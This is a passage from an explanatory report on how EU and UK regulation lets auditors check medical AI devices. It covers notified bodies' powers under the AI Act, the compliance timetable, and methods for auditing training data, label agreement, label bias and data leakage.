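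Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The company has to describe the steps of development, including any use of models trained by others, and explain its main design choices and what it designed the system to optimise. It must say where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. The annex also requires test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the responsible people, but does not mention logs of training runs. Small and mid-sized companies may provide all this in simplified form, on a template that the Commission still has to write and that notified bodies will have to accept. Many medical AI companies are small, so the length of the template could greatly affect how much detail notified bodies receive.

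Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so the company does not need a second certificate. MDCG 2025-6, guidance issued in 2025 by the national device authorities and the EU's AI Board, explains how the two laws fit together. Team-NB cites the guidance's answer to question 27 as confirmation of the single procedure.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. Although its official purpose is simplification, it added to what notified bodies must check in a medical device. The previous version of Article 43(3) applied the rules on access to data and models, extra tests and retraining. The new version adds an assessment of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and continued surveillance of that system after certification. The preamble calls this a technical correction and says that companies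 can build the new elements into their existing quality system.

### What a notified body can demand

The notified body's powers are in Annex VII of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the full wording. For medical devices, they come to this:

| What the notified body can get | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full access to the training, tuning and test sets | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires; by remote access where appropriate, with security safeguards |
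| More evidence, or more tests by the maker | Where it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Tests that it carries out itself | Where the maker's tests do not satisfy it; it must then run adequate tests, as appropriate |
| The model, including its relevant parameters | Only if necessary, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, on a reasoned request, and subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets |
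| The premises where the maker designs, develops and tests the system | For surveillance of the quality management system, with periodic audits in which it may also run additional tests |

Access to the datasets is the biggest change. A reviewer could compare the patient codes in the training and test sets or ask an independent radiologist to reread a few hundred of the films, neither of which is part of the ordinary 510(k) process.

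If the training data fail the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain what was wrong with the data. The company then has to retrain the model before it applies again. Adding a warning to the instructions is not enough.

A notified body can get access to the model only after exhausting other ways to check it. Running the software on new films can answer most questions about accuracy, so the body must rule out such a test first. A request for access might succeed if the body suspected that the software was recognising one hospital's portable scanner instead of pneumonia, and no available films could show which it was. Even then, the company could invoke trade-secret law. The Act does not spell out how to settle such a dispute, but the company has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs the certificate.

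The rights have other limits. Annex VII does not expressly mention the complete log of training runs, so a notified body would have to request it as further evidence. The company must open its datasets, but Annex VII does not oblige the hospitals that supplied the films to open their medical records, so the notified body can't check whether a patient really had pneumonia if the company can't. It is also unclear how the new rights fit with the MDR's sampling rules. If reviewers continue to read only representative files in the lower-risk classes, they may never open the datasets of some products.

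Niemiec and colleagues found another obstacle in the Act's rules on bias. A company may, as an exception, process sensitive data such as patients' ethnicity to find and correct bias, but it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so the data may be gone before the notified body can check them. The exception also forbids the company to let other parties access the data, and on a strict reading that could include the notified body. The pneumonia company could report that it had compared missed cases across ethnic groups and found no difference, and the reviewer could not repeat the comparison. The problem is smaller if the company has another legal basis for keeping the data, such as the patients' explicit consent.

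Notified bodies hold all these rights, and their staff must keep what they see confidential. Hospitals, researchers and patients get no access under Annex VII.

### The timetable

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to keep devices under the Act and move the date to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the law on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. The final text kept both provisions, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes made after the political agreement as mainly technical.

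Many products will have longer to comply. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, the company must still comply by 2 August 2030. Niemiec and colleagues count public hospitals among these authorities. If the pneumonia company launches in July 2028, it could sell the same version to private clinics indefinitely without any notified body having used the new right to see its data. It would have until August 2030 to comply for public hospitals. The rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, and perhaps to put off improvements that would count as a significant change.

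Notified bodies doubt they will be ready. They need a designation under the AI Act in addition to the one they hold under the MDR. In its comment on the agreement, Team-NB expected that national authorities might be able to start designations in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the notified bodies and assess the products. If designation took a year, companies would have about half a year for the assessments. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and differences between countries, and warns that the missing standards will make each assessment more complicated. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that will grant the designations.

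Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier designation, but they also know from experience how long one takes. The final law partly accommodates them. Existing notified bodies may temporarily assess AI devices if their MDR designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence, including having permanent staff with experience of the relevant AI and data. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the high-risk requirements take effect. The article itself gives only the deadline for applying, so it is unclear from the text what a notified body that applies on the last day may do while it waits.

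A designation will also specify which kinds of AI the body may assess. The law has separate codes for generative AI and for systems that process images or video, text, structured data, and signals or audio. A body whose reviewers understand X-ray software will not automatically be allowed to certify a chatbot.

Notified bodies will also have to work faster on all devices. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets uniform procedures for their assessments. RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies* reports that time limits, with rules for pausing them, apply from 25 February 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that notified bodies have raised concerns about whether they have the resources. A reviewer facing a deadline may accept the company's description of 200,000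 films rather than use an optional right to inspect them. From 2028, notified bodies must publish annual reports on their activities, which might be detailed enough to show how often they use their new powers.

### The dispute over double regulation

Industry associations, including MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed, proposed applying the AI requirements through the device rules alone, so that companies would comply with one law instead of two. Their members already have to satisfy the MDR on risk management, testing, documentation and monitoring. The AI Act covers the same subjects with its own definitions, standards and guidance. Even with a single certificate, a company has to show that it meets both sets of requirements.

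During the negotiations, Parliament proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's first annex, where the Act applies directly, to Section B, where it applies mainly through changes to the law for each sector. The final agreement moved machinery but not medical devices. Instead, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit them only if overall protection does not fall. Data governance requirements would be hard to limit under this test because the MDR covers dataset quality only implicitly.

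Team-NB says that the choice of section makes no difference to what developers must do, because the EU would have copied the AI requirements into the MDR. That may be true, but the machinery law suggests that the choice could matter for reviewers. The Commission must carry the AI Act's requirements on data, documentation, testing, quality management and monitoring over into machinery law, but Annex VII is not on that list. If the EU treated medical devices the same way, developers would still have to use representative data, but notified bodies could lose their explicit right to inspect those data unless lawmakers wrote it into the MDR.

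The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR has reopened the question. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device rules the main framework, limit how far the AI Act applies to devices, and cover AI-specific requirements in the ordinary conformity assessment. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists other changes, including looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. If a product moved down to a class in which makers certify themselves, it would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk under the AI Act.

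TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, opposes an exit from the AI Act. In September 2026, it asked in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* whether lawmakers wanted to demand AI tests while deleting the AI rules. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

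TÜV companies earn money from such checks, so their association has an interest in keeping them. Its argument still has some merit, because a company can fill in one set of forms instead of two without anyone losing the right to see its training data. Industry's complaint about duplication is a good reason to merge the documents and definitions, but not to drop the inspection rights, which have no equivalent in the MDR.

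The committee's vote does not change the law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. Until they do, medical devices remain under the AI Act, and the date of 2 August 2028 still applies.

### A software-only certifier and the British rules

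Most notified bodies for medical devices certify many kinds of product, from syringes to scanners. Scarlet certifies only medical software, including AI, and has official status in both the EU and Britain. It offers software companies faster certification by reviewers who specialise in their kind of product. Having such reviewers could help it meet the AI Act's requirement for permanent staff who understand AI and data, which may be hard for a body that mainly reviews hardware. Scarlet applies the same law as its competitors and has the same rights to data and models. No notified body has yet had to apply the Act's high-risk requirements, so it is too early to tell whether specialists make more use of those rights.

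The UK has not adopted the AI Act, and the MDR applies only in Northern Ireland. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, based on older EU directives, still govern sales. Private organisations called approved bodies do the work of notified bodies, but without the AI Act's express right to inspect datasets. Under these rules, makers can put much software into class I and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move many such products into higher classes, which would require outside review for the first time.

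Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices for a transitional period, and the MHRA has proposed making this permanent. The pneumonia company could then sell there with its European certificate. British patients would benefit from any check a notified body had made of the training data. They would also be affected if the EU weakened those checks, although Britain no longer has a vote on them.

Since 2024, the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on selected AI products to find out what evidence regulators should ask for. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Medtech Insight reports that the MHRA is also ready to change its approach to devices that hospitals make for themselves. This will matter for hospitals that train their own models, because they are both the developer and the customer, so no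 outside company has to give them evidence about the model.

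## Checking the training data and its labels

An auditor who gains access to the pneumonia company's 200,000 X-rays can find good questions to ask about them in the work of STANDING Together. This international project began in 2021 with racial and ethnic bias in medical AI and later widened its scope to other groups at risk. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's 29 recommendations. Eighteen cover what the builders of a health dataset should document, and 11 cover what developers should check and report when they use one.

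More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations. The first online vote had 194 participants, and 26 people settled the final text at a two-day meeting in Birmingham, England, where an item needed 70% of the votes to be kept. The recommendations are voluntary, although a regulator could make them compulsory. Like the FDA's draft guidance, they mostly cover what developers should describe, and an auditor still has to verify those descriptions.

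### Where the records came from

The recommendations include stating the origin of the data, which is the event or setting that first produced them, such as visits to a particular emergency department. A company can be several steps removed from that origin. For example, if it bought a collection assembled from two older ones, the images may include X-rays from both a tuberculosis screening programme and emergency patients, with nothing in the files to tell them apart.

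The auditor can test the company's account by drawing 100 films at random and asking the hospitals, which hold the key to the code numbers, to find the originals. If 3% of the collection came from somewhere else, a random 100 would include at least one such film about 95% of the time. A summary such as "200,000 X-rays from three hospitals, 2015 to 2023" would not show that those films were included, that one hospital supplied 170,000 of the total, or that another replaced its scanners halfway through.

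The auditor must also establish whether the company had the right to use the films. EU data protection law gives health data special protection, and a company needs one of a limited number of legal grounds to use them, such as the patient's explicit consent. Niemiec and colleagues note that Article 10 of the AI Act also requires attention to the original purpose of the data collection. If a patient had an X-ray for a cough, for example, that purpose was treatment rather than product development.

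The evidence here is the consent form or privacy notice the hospital used at the time, the ethics approval and the data agreement. The auditor should compare their terms and dates with what the company did. For example, permission for "research" may not cover a commercial product, and an approval for films taken before 2020 does not cover those taken in 2021. Alderman and colleagues want the documentation to state what patients learned about the use of their data, or to state that they learned nothing or that this is unknown. A summary that only declares compliance with applicable law does not include any of this information.

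Data on ethnicity need a separate check. The AI Act's exception for finding and correcting bias applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and the company must record why. The auditor should ask for that record. Niemiec and colleagues point out that the company may struggle to justify using such data before it has signs that the model works differently in different groups. However, the company may need the data to find those signs.

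### Who is in the data and who is missing

Suppose the hospitals' database query returned 260,000 films and the company kept 200,000. The company may say in its summary only that it removed unsuitable films. The auditor needs the exclusion log, which should give a reason for every rejected film, and should compare the excluded patients with the rest. If the company dropped films for poor positioning, it may have lost many patients who were too weak to stand, including some of the sickest. If it kept no log, a hospital can rerun the original query so the auditor can identify the missing films.

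*Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)* (Chew and Ngiam, 2026) combined the advice of 30 frameworks and added two useful checks. The first is whether the data contain a fair mix of mild and severe disease and of other conditions the software could mistake for it. A model trained only on obvious pneumonias and healthy lungs has had no training on heart failure, which can look similar on an X-ray. The second is how much time passed between the X-ray and the diagnosis used as its label. A diagnosis made ten days later may refer to a pneumonia the patient caught in hospital.

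An exclusion log will not include people who never reached the three hospitals. Alderman and colleagues give the example of large urban hospitals, whose records may leave out people in remote areas. To detect such gaps, the auditor has to compare the dataset with outside figures, such as attendance statistics for the emergency departments where the company hopes to sell.

This comparison should start from the intended-use statement and cover age, sex, severity of disease, type of scanner and anything else that might affect the result. The auditor needs counts as well as percentages. If women over 80 make up 6% of emergency patients but only 1% of the company's 200,000 films, they are underrepresented, but the company still has 2,000 films of them. A dataset of 2,000 films with the correct 6% would match the target population but contain only 120 films of these women, with perhaps 12 showing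 pneumonia, which is very little to learn from.

Broad categories can also hide small groups of patients. When a company merges data from several hospitals, it may combine small ethnic groups into "other", and it may have no ethnicity data for a third of the patients. Alderman and colleagues therefore ask for the proportion of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and for the original codes where possible. They also recommend looking at combinations such as age and sex together. Only 8 of the 66 documents that Rebocho and colleagues reviewed discussed whether data were representative.

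Missing values raise a similar problem. Suppose the next version of the software also uses the patient's blood oxygen level, and 10% of the records lack it. Developers often fill such gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. The simplest estimate is the average, but nurses may have skipped the measurement for patients who looked well or for those they rushed to intensive care, and the average is wrong for both groups. Because a statement such as "We imputed missing values" doesn't include how many were missing or why, the auditor needs the table as it was before anyone filled the gaps, and should check whether values are missing more often in some groups than in others.

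Training data can be inaccurate even when no values are missing. Alderman and colleagues note that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, overestimate it in people with darker skin. An auditor who checked only for missing values would not detect this error, so the documentation should identify the device used for each measurement.

Labels can also be missing. If a radiologist's report does not mention pneumonia, the radiologist may have ruled it out or may have been asked about something else, such as a broken rib. A company that labels such a report "no pneumonia" has filled in a missing value, even if it does not describe it that way in its summary.

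### How far readers agree

To check the labels, an auditor needs the labelling records, especially each reader's individual answers. A description such as "labelled by experienced radiologists" doesn't specify whether one reader or three labelled each film, or how often the readers disagreed.

The usual measure of agreement between two readers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two radiologists each read the same 1,000 films:

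| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reader A: no pneumonia | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 920 films, or 92%. But each of them calls 10% of the films pneumonia. If they did so at random, both would choose "pneumonia" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of films and "no pneumonia" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by luck. The formula, as given in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, is:

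kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These readers achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the disease is. If each reader had called half of the films pneumonia and they had still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.84. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa values can therefore be compared across studies only in broad terms. They describe an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by how rare a disease is. For the table above, AC1 is about 0.90.

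A company could therefore truthfully report agreement of 92%, 0.56 or 0.90 for the same two readers. The auditor should ask for the four counts in the table, which show that at least one reader saw pneumonia on 140 films and both saw it on only 60 of them.

Published studies show the same effect. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays*, readers of films from children exposed to tuberculosis at home agreed 91.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51. *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* compared two reports on each of 169 films of children with suspected pneumonia. Agreement was lower, at 78%, but kappa was higher, at 0.70.

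Training and clear definitions seem to help readers agree, although the differences between studies make this hard to prove. Three trainee paediatricians who read 200 films for *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting chest X-rays on children* reached an overall kappa of only 0.2. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, readers in Kenya who followed a World Health Organization standard reached 0.68 for confirmed pneumonia but agreed much less on the vaguer category "other infiltrate".

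Taking labels from written reports adds a second source of disagreement, because people can interpret the same report differently. *Extraction of clinical data on major pulmonary diseases from unstructured radiologic reports* found kappa values from 0.384 to 0.941 among doctors who labelled chest X-ray reports, depending on the disease and the hospital.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested how such disagreement affects the finished model. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each rated the severity of the same 60 cases on a five-point scale, using six items such as heart rate and blood pressure. The team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the worst pair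 agreed no more than expected by chance. A hospital could get quite different advice depending on which consultant had labelled the data. However, 60 cases is a very small training set, so some of the disagreement may reflect unstable models more than differences between doctors.

Taking a majority vote of all 11 consultants did not solve the problem. In most cases, the team got better models by taking the vote only among consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. An auditor cannot conclude from this that those consultants were right, since a doctor can be consistently wrong. A company still has good reason to keep every individual vote, because nobody can try another way of combining the votes if only the majority answer is kept.

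The most direct check is to have new radiologists label a sample without seeing the original labels. If one film in ten is labeled as pneumonia, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 such films, so the auditor should draw 200 films with the label and 200 without it. Where possible, the new radiologists should also see later CT scans and laboratory results, because someone who sees only the same film can repeat the first reader's mistake. The auditor will again need the hospitals' help to get these records.

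Suppose the new readers find pneumonia on 6 of the 200 films labelled "no pneumonia". The company has 180,000 films with that label, so an estimated 5,400 of them show missed pneumonia, compared with 20,000 films labelled as pneumonia. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 11,500. If most of the six came from uncertain reports that the company had treated as negative, the auditor has also found a likely cause of the errors.

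### When the label measures the wrong thing

Readers can agree perfectly on a label that measures the wrong thing. The best-known example in medicine involved no readers, because the label was a sum of money. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, revealed the problem in October 2019 in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

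The researchers got access through one of the maker's customers, a large academic hospital. They obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, the insurance data that went into the scores, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs. They also knew what the maker had trained the algorithm to predict. They had no contact with the maker until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

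The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for a programme that offered more nursing support and appointments, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure need fairly. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

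Counts of recorded conditions can understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because they collect fewer diagnoses. But test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

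The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from its label, because the maker had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year and treated the result as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers' possible explanations include poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

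The software did predict costs accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The maker could have truthfully stated in a model card that the software ignored race and predicted its target about equally well for both groups. To find the fault, someone had to compare the scores with a measure of health that the maker had not used as the label.

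Cost was an understandable choice of label, since the programme was partly meant to save money and much of the industry used the same label. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

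Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but their decisions barely changed the share of Black patients enrolled. It was 19.2%, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

When the researchers contacted the maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the maker then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This was an experiment on the company's data, and the improved version was not yet available when the paper appeared.

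The researchers also offered free help to other organisations that wanted to remove bias from their algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. The paper did not name the algorithm or its maker, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment. Five years later, STANDING Together recommended that dataset builders flag any label that stands in for something else, giving the example of cost used in place of need.

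### Why representative data are not enough

The Obermeyer study gives the clearest support for the objection that representative data alone do not make a model fair. Adding more Black patients to the training data would have improved the cost predictions but left the bias in place, because those patients' costs would also have been too low relative to their health needs. Alderman and colleagues accept this point, writing that even data without measurement error would reflect inequalities in society.

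Representation in the training data still matters. They also cite an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that worked less well for women because its training data contained too few of them. More data from women could help. They cite chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in underserved groups after training on large public collections. In a case like that, an auditor could relabel a separate sample from each group. If the original labels are equally good in all groups, the cause may be a shortage of X-rays. If the labels are worse in one group, adding X-rays with the same kind of label will not solve the problem.

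Developers can also adjust a model directly, for example by using different thresholds for different groups. STANDING Together does not endorse such methods, because researchers still disagree about their validity, but it asks developers to report them. Several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so someone has to choose between them. Obermeyer and colleagues chose to compare health at equal scores because hospitals used the scores to decide who needed help.

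### Recording provenance along the way

Much of this checking is slow because the auditor has to reconstruct decisions that people made years earlier. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording these decisions as they happen. Its AI Fairness Provenance Record is a structured file that documents where the data came from, which versions of the model existed, how the model reached each decision and how its results differed between groups.

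One simulation used 1,000 invented patients to test predictions of who would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers set men's odds of returning about 26% lower than those of equally ill women. They then trained two kinds of model and measured the gap in sensitivity between men and women. In a logistic regression, a simple model that is easy to inspect, the gap was 25.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. In a random forest, a more complex model that combines many decision trees, it was 5.5 points, which could easily have been chance. A model that is easy to inspect is therefore not necessarily fairer, although one small simulation cannot show which kind is fairer in general.

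The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew what they had planted. In their invented data, men returned to hospital less often, so a model that predicted fewer returns for men was correct about returns. In a real hospital, an auditor would have to find out whether men needed less care or only received less. A provenance record can show where the label came from, but to settle that question the auditor would need independent evidence of illness, such as the laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

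Developers can protect such records with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing the file changes its hash, so an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered an entry since the hash was made. If an engineer originally entered the wrong hospital, however, the hash will still match, and the auditor will find the mistake only by asking the hospital for the original film.

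## Checking how the model was trained

A company can publish a misleading test result even with good films and accurate labels. A mistake in splitting or preparing the films, choosing a version of the software, or setting the threshold can raise the published figures without making the software better. Many such mistakes are forms of data leakage, and an auditor has to look for them in the company's code and records.

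### The same patient in training and testing

If films of the same person end up in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising people instead of disease. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) demonstrated this with recordings of brain activity from people with and without depression. The researchers trained a program only to tell individuals apart, without giving it any diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of each person it identified then separated the two groups perfectly. A model trained to detect depression had an AUROC of 0.9996 when parts of one person's recording could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.939 when they could not.

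The inflation can be much larger when the data contain little real signal. Liu, Krohn and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment*, tried to predict whether pieces of a patient's bowel tumour would grow when implanted in mice. This was laboratory research, not a test of a clinical product, but it isolates the effect of the split because the team ran the same pipeline several ways on the same data. They had 1,007 implantation attempts from 381 tumours and repeated each experiment with 100 different splits.

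| How they split the attempts | Data used to fit the preprocessing | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| At random | All | 0.691 |
| At random | Training set only | 0.684 |
| Keeping each tumour's attempts together | Training set only | 0.538 |
| Keeping each patient's attempts together | Training set only | 0.549 |

With clean preprocessing and a random split between training and test data, the model scored 0.684, which seemed better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. About four fifths of that advantage disappeared when all the data from each tumour was kept together in either the training set or the test set.

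The repeated attempts explain most of this. The team implanted 254 of the tumours exactly twice. Both attempts succeeded for 87 tumours, both failed for 87, and the other 80 had one success and one failure. Suppose a model has seen one attempt from each of these tumours in training and has to predict the other. If it recognises the tumour from details such as the patient's age and the tumour's stage, and repeats the outcome it saw, it will be right for 174 of the 254, or about 69%, without learning anything about why tumours grow. This approach won't work on a new tumour, because the model has no earlier outcome to repeat.

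An auditor can start looking for this problem by comparing the patient codes in the pneumonia company's training and test sets. That could miss people who visited two of the three hospitals and have a different code at each. The hospitals can use their keys to match these patients, or the auditor can search for nearly identical images. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) recommends checking for leakage by patient, visit, image, segment, site and time. Developers often add rotated or brightened copies of films to the training set, and every copy has to stay in the same set as its original.

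If the training and test sets share patients, the auditor should remove those patients from the test set and recalculate the results, because the effect of the overlap varies. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model for reading pathology slides was 3 to 8 percentage points more accurate on leaked cases than on clean ones. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026), 18 of 217 test notes came from patients in the training set, and removing them did not lower the scores. But with so few shared notes, even a 20-point advantage on them would have raised overall accuracy by less than two points.

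### Inputs recorded after the event

Leakage can also come through a model's inputs. Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes for billing after a patient has left, so a model that uses those codes to predict what will happen during the stay relies on information that would not yet be available. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using records of 422,534 admissions. The models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, better than published models that had many more kinds of input. Their strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

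One model also relied on the code for a minor eye injury. The researchers suggest that staff record such small problems mainly when a patient is stable. An auditor who looked only for obviously suspicious inputs would probably have missed this code.

The team then read 100 published studies that used the same family of hospital databases. Of the 92 that predicted events within a single hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that stay, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

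The current pneumonia software uses only X-rays, so it avoids this problem, but a later version that also uses the patient's record might not. For example, if the company adds current medicines as an input, the model could learn to predict pneumonia from antibiotics that a doctor prescribed after diagnosing it.

The auditor should establish the moment of prediction, here the arrival of the film, and then find out when each input became available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the hospital's system stored the value, because other timestamps can mislead. Coders add even the "present on admission" flag for conditions after they have assigned the codes. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* (2026) is an example of good practice. Its intensive-care models estimated blood results without using any from the current or previous hour,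 since a doctor at the bedside might not have them yet.

### Preparing the data in the right order

Before training, developers usually adjust the data, for instance by scaling the brightness of images or filling in missing values. These adjustments depend on settings, such as the average used to fill a gap. If the company calculates that average from all its patients, information from the test set enters the training. Liu, Krohn and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data first and calculating every setting from the training part. They then applied those settings unchanged to the test part and evaluated the final model once.

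In their data, getting this order wrong added less than 0.01 to the AUROC, but other preparation errors can matter more. Suppose the pneumonia company copies its pneumonia films several times before the split to give the model more examples. Copies of the same film will then end up in both sets. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026), on appendicitis in children, notes that published descriptions often don't reveal preparation errors, so an auditor has to read the code to check that the split comes first.

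### How common leakage is

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. They sorted the errors into eight types, from having no test set to testing on patients unlike those the claim is about. One study they cite predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. By May 2024, the project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

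The list includes only reviews that found problems, so these totals do not show how common the problems are. Reviews of a single disease give a better idea of the consequences. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 studies. Studies that confirmed splitting their data by patient averaged 78.5% accuracy, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) found a similar gap across 19 studies, with average accuracies of 95.5% where leakage was high and 80.2% where there was none.

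Studies that split their data carelessly may also have used easier data, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. A comparison within one study avoids that problem. In one of the Alzheimer's studies, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers validated the model properly.

Young and colleagues also found that the share of studies using high-risk methods fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The earlier period contained only three studies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. All these figures come from published research, and nobody can count leakage in commercial products the same way unless companies open their training records.

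### Choosing a version and opening the test set

Suppose the pneumonia company's engineers have 20 versions, each of which would catch 85% of pneumonias in the long run. On a test with 100 pneumonia films, luck moves each result by a few points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will catch about 91 on average. The gain is smaller if the versions miss many of the same films, as similar models usually do. A company that picks a version this way can truthfully report that it caught 91 of 100 pneumonias, but hospitals should expect it to catch 85%. Companies should therefore choose the version using the tuning set.

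The FDA deals with repeated testing in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on images. The guidance excludes triage software such as the pneumonia product, but the same reasoning applies. The agency prefers new test cases for each new version. If a company wants to reuse old ones, the FDA recommends that it:

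- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that keeps growing;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each case;
- show developers only summary results, never the cases or the results for each case;
- log who used the test data, under what conditions and with what result.

The log should include tests that the company never reported to the agency. The FDA also wants separate results for reused and new cases. If the software does much better on the reused ones, the company has probably tuned it to them.

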